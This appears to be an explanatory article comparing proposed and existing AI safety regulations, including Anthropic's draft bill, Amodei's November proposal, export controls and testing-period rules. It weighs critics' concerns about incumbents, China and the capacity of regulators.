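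If Anthropic's draft bill follows the company's June framework, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual research spending exceeds $1 billion. Counting research spending closes part of the gap in the House draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

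### Amodei's proposal in November

Amodei asked for much more in his essay of November 30. Developers would have to assess risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally. According to Mathur, a government agency or licensed private organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if they considered the risk unacceptable. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Capabilities couldn't pass certain levels until safety measures had caught up.

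InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that states could add stricter rules, and that companies would still be liable for harm they caused even if they had followed the proposed rules. Without this liability, a company that had passed the official tests would be less responsible for harm from anything those tests had missed, so it would have less reason to run more tests of its own.

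The only number of days in the proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. The wait doesn't require any testing before release, so a company could sell the model from the first day of the wait unless a regulator blocked the release.

The November proposal is hard to reconcile with the October draft, which would override state rules and limit government action to cases of imminent catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called that draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other developers had done, though weaker than a rival bill. In November he praised Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he complained that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported.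 Amodei has promised to make the stronger proposals one of his top priorities, and whether Anthropic lobbies for them will be better evidence of its commitment than either document.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Minimum testing time | Who can stop a release | Whom it binds | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | No | The company | One company each | Not established |
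| Anthropic's trust | No | The board it elects | Anthropic | Not established |
| OpenAI's safety committee | No | The committee | OpenAI | Its chair declined to say |
| EU AI Act and code | 20 business days, as a guideline | European Commission | All developers under the Act; signatories under the code | Not established |
| June executive order | No; at most 30 days | Nobody | Volunteers | Not established |
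| Export controls | No | Commerce Department | Anthropic, in this case | Stopped two models for 18 days |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | No | Nobody, formally | OpenAI | Delayed general release by 13 days |
| White House accord | No | The company | Six signatories | Not established |
| Anthropic's October draft | No | A federal judge | Large developers | Not law |
| Amodei's November proposal | No; 60–90 days before use in research | Regulators | Frontier developers | Not law |

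Only the two interventions in June clearly delayed customers' access, and neither applied a general rule about testing. Officials acted quickly on specific concerns and decided as they went along when each model could return. The arrangements companies helped write are more predictable, but there is little evidence they have delayed anything.

### Would rules protect the biggest companies?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would help the companies already at the top, because they can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules themselves. Supporters of such rules usually reply that most proposals exempt small companies. That exemption protects a start-up with a few customers, but not one that has just grown large enough to compete with OpenAI.

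A fixed testing period would probably hurt that newcomer more than it hurt OpenAI, because an established company can sell its previous model during the wait and a company with its first frontier model has nothing comparable to sell. A law could reduce the disadvantage by giving new developers early access to evaluators, but exempting their models altogether would leave a dangerous gap in testing.

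Other critics have the opposite fear, that companies will carry on much as before despite the rules. Westover and Sheffield warn that developers could continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. They think nobody can yet reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so a regulator might approve one simply because the available tests found nothing. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again might still avoid causing a long delay. Amodei suggests that the government inspect and authorise private evaluators, which would help only if it was willing to remove the lenient ones.

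### Would China catch up?

The men who persuaded Trump to drop the 90-day review worried about Chinese competition, and critics of June's shutdown said it gave Chinese developers valuable time. Amodei estimates that American developers are generally 6 to 12 months ahead. He wants to protect that lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and making American models harder to steal or copy, InfoCom reports.

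A country loses little of its technical lead if companies delay only a model's release and researchers can use the model while testers examine it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for this approach and compares it with drug regulation, in which laboratories keep developing new compounds while regulators decide what pharmacies can sell. But the comparison is imperfect, because an AI model can do serious damage while it is still inside the laboratory.

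Amodei's wait before research use would use up more of the lead. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would set research back by 15 days if the new model made it 20% faster, or 45 days if it made it twice as fast. One such delay would still leave most of a 6-month lead, but the delays would add up over several generations of models unless export controls also slowed Chinese developers or China adopted a similar rule.

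Stricter chip controls could make a shared limit harder to negotiate. China has already complained, according to Observer, that the American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, and stricter controls would strengthen that suspicion.

### Can officials keep up?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need and that laws change much more slowly than AI does. He notes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulation. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then. He proposes combining government standards with private evaluators, who could hire specialists faster than an agency can.

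A deadline like the executive order's 30-day limit would also stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely. But if the model went on sale automatically when the time ran out, testers with an unexplained result would be in the same position as OpenAI's team before GPT-4o's release. A better rule would let testers extend the period if they gave a specific reason. Amodei's proposal has a similar provision for research use, which would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait.

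Officials might also abuse the power to block models. In June, Amodei wrote that this power should cover only four kinds of risk and include protection against political favouritism. That partly answers Le Pogam's later complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who would control it. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the Commerce Department restricted its models. Requiring a judge's approval would make a politically motivated shutdown harder, but it would also slow down a justified one.

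### What could pass

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down isn't enough. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules. In comments to TechCrunch quoted by Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that Amodei's waiting periods were "too fast" and that his plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

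Even a weaker bill would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. If every Democrat supported a bill, they would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House.

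Wiblin sees better chances for measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft, or for provisions added to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. He also thinks protection for whistleblowers at AI companies might win enough votes. This wouldn't add testing time, but it could make it safer for testers to report when a company cuts testing short to meet a launch date.
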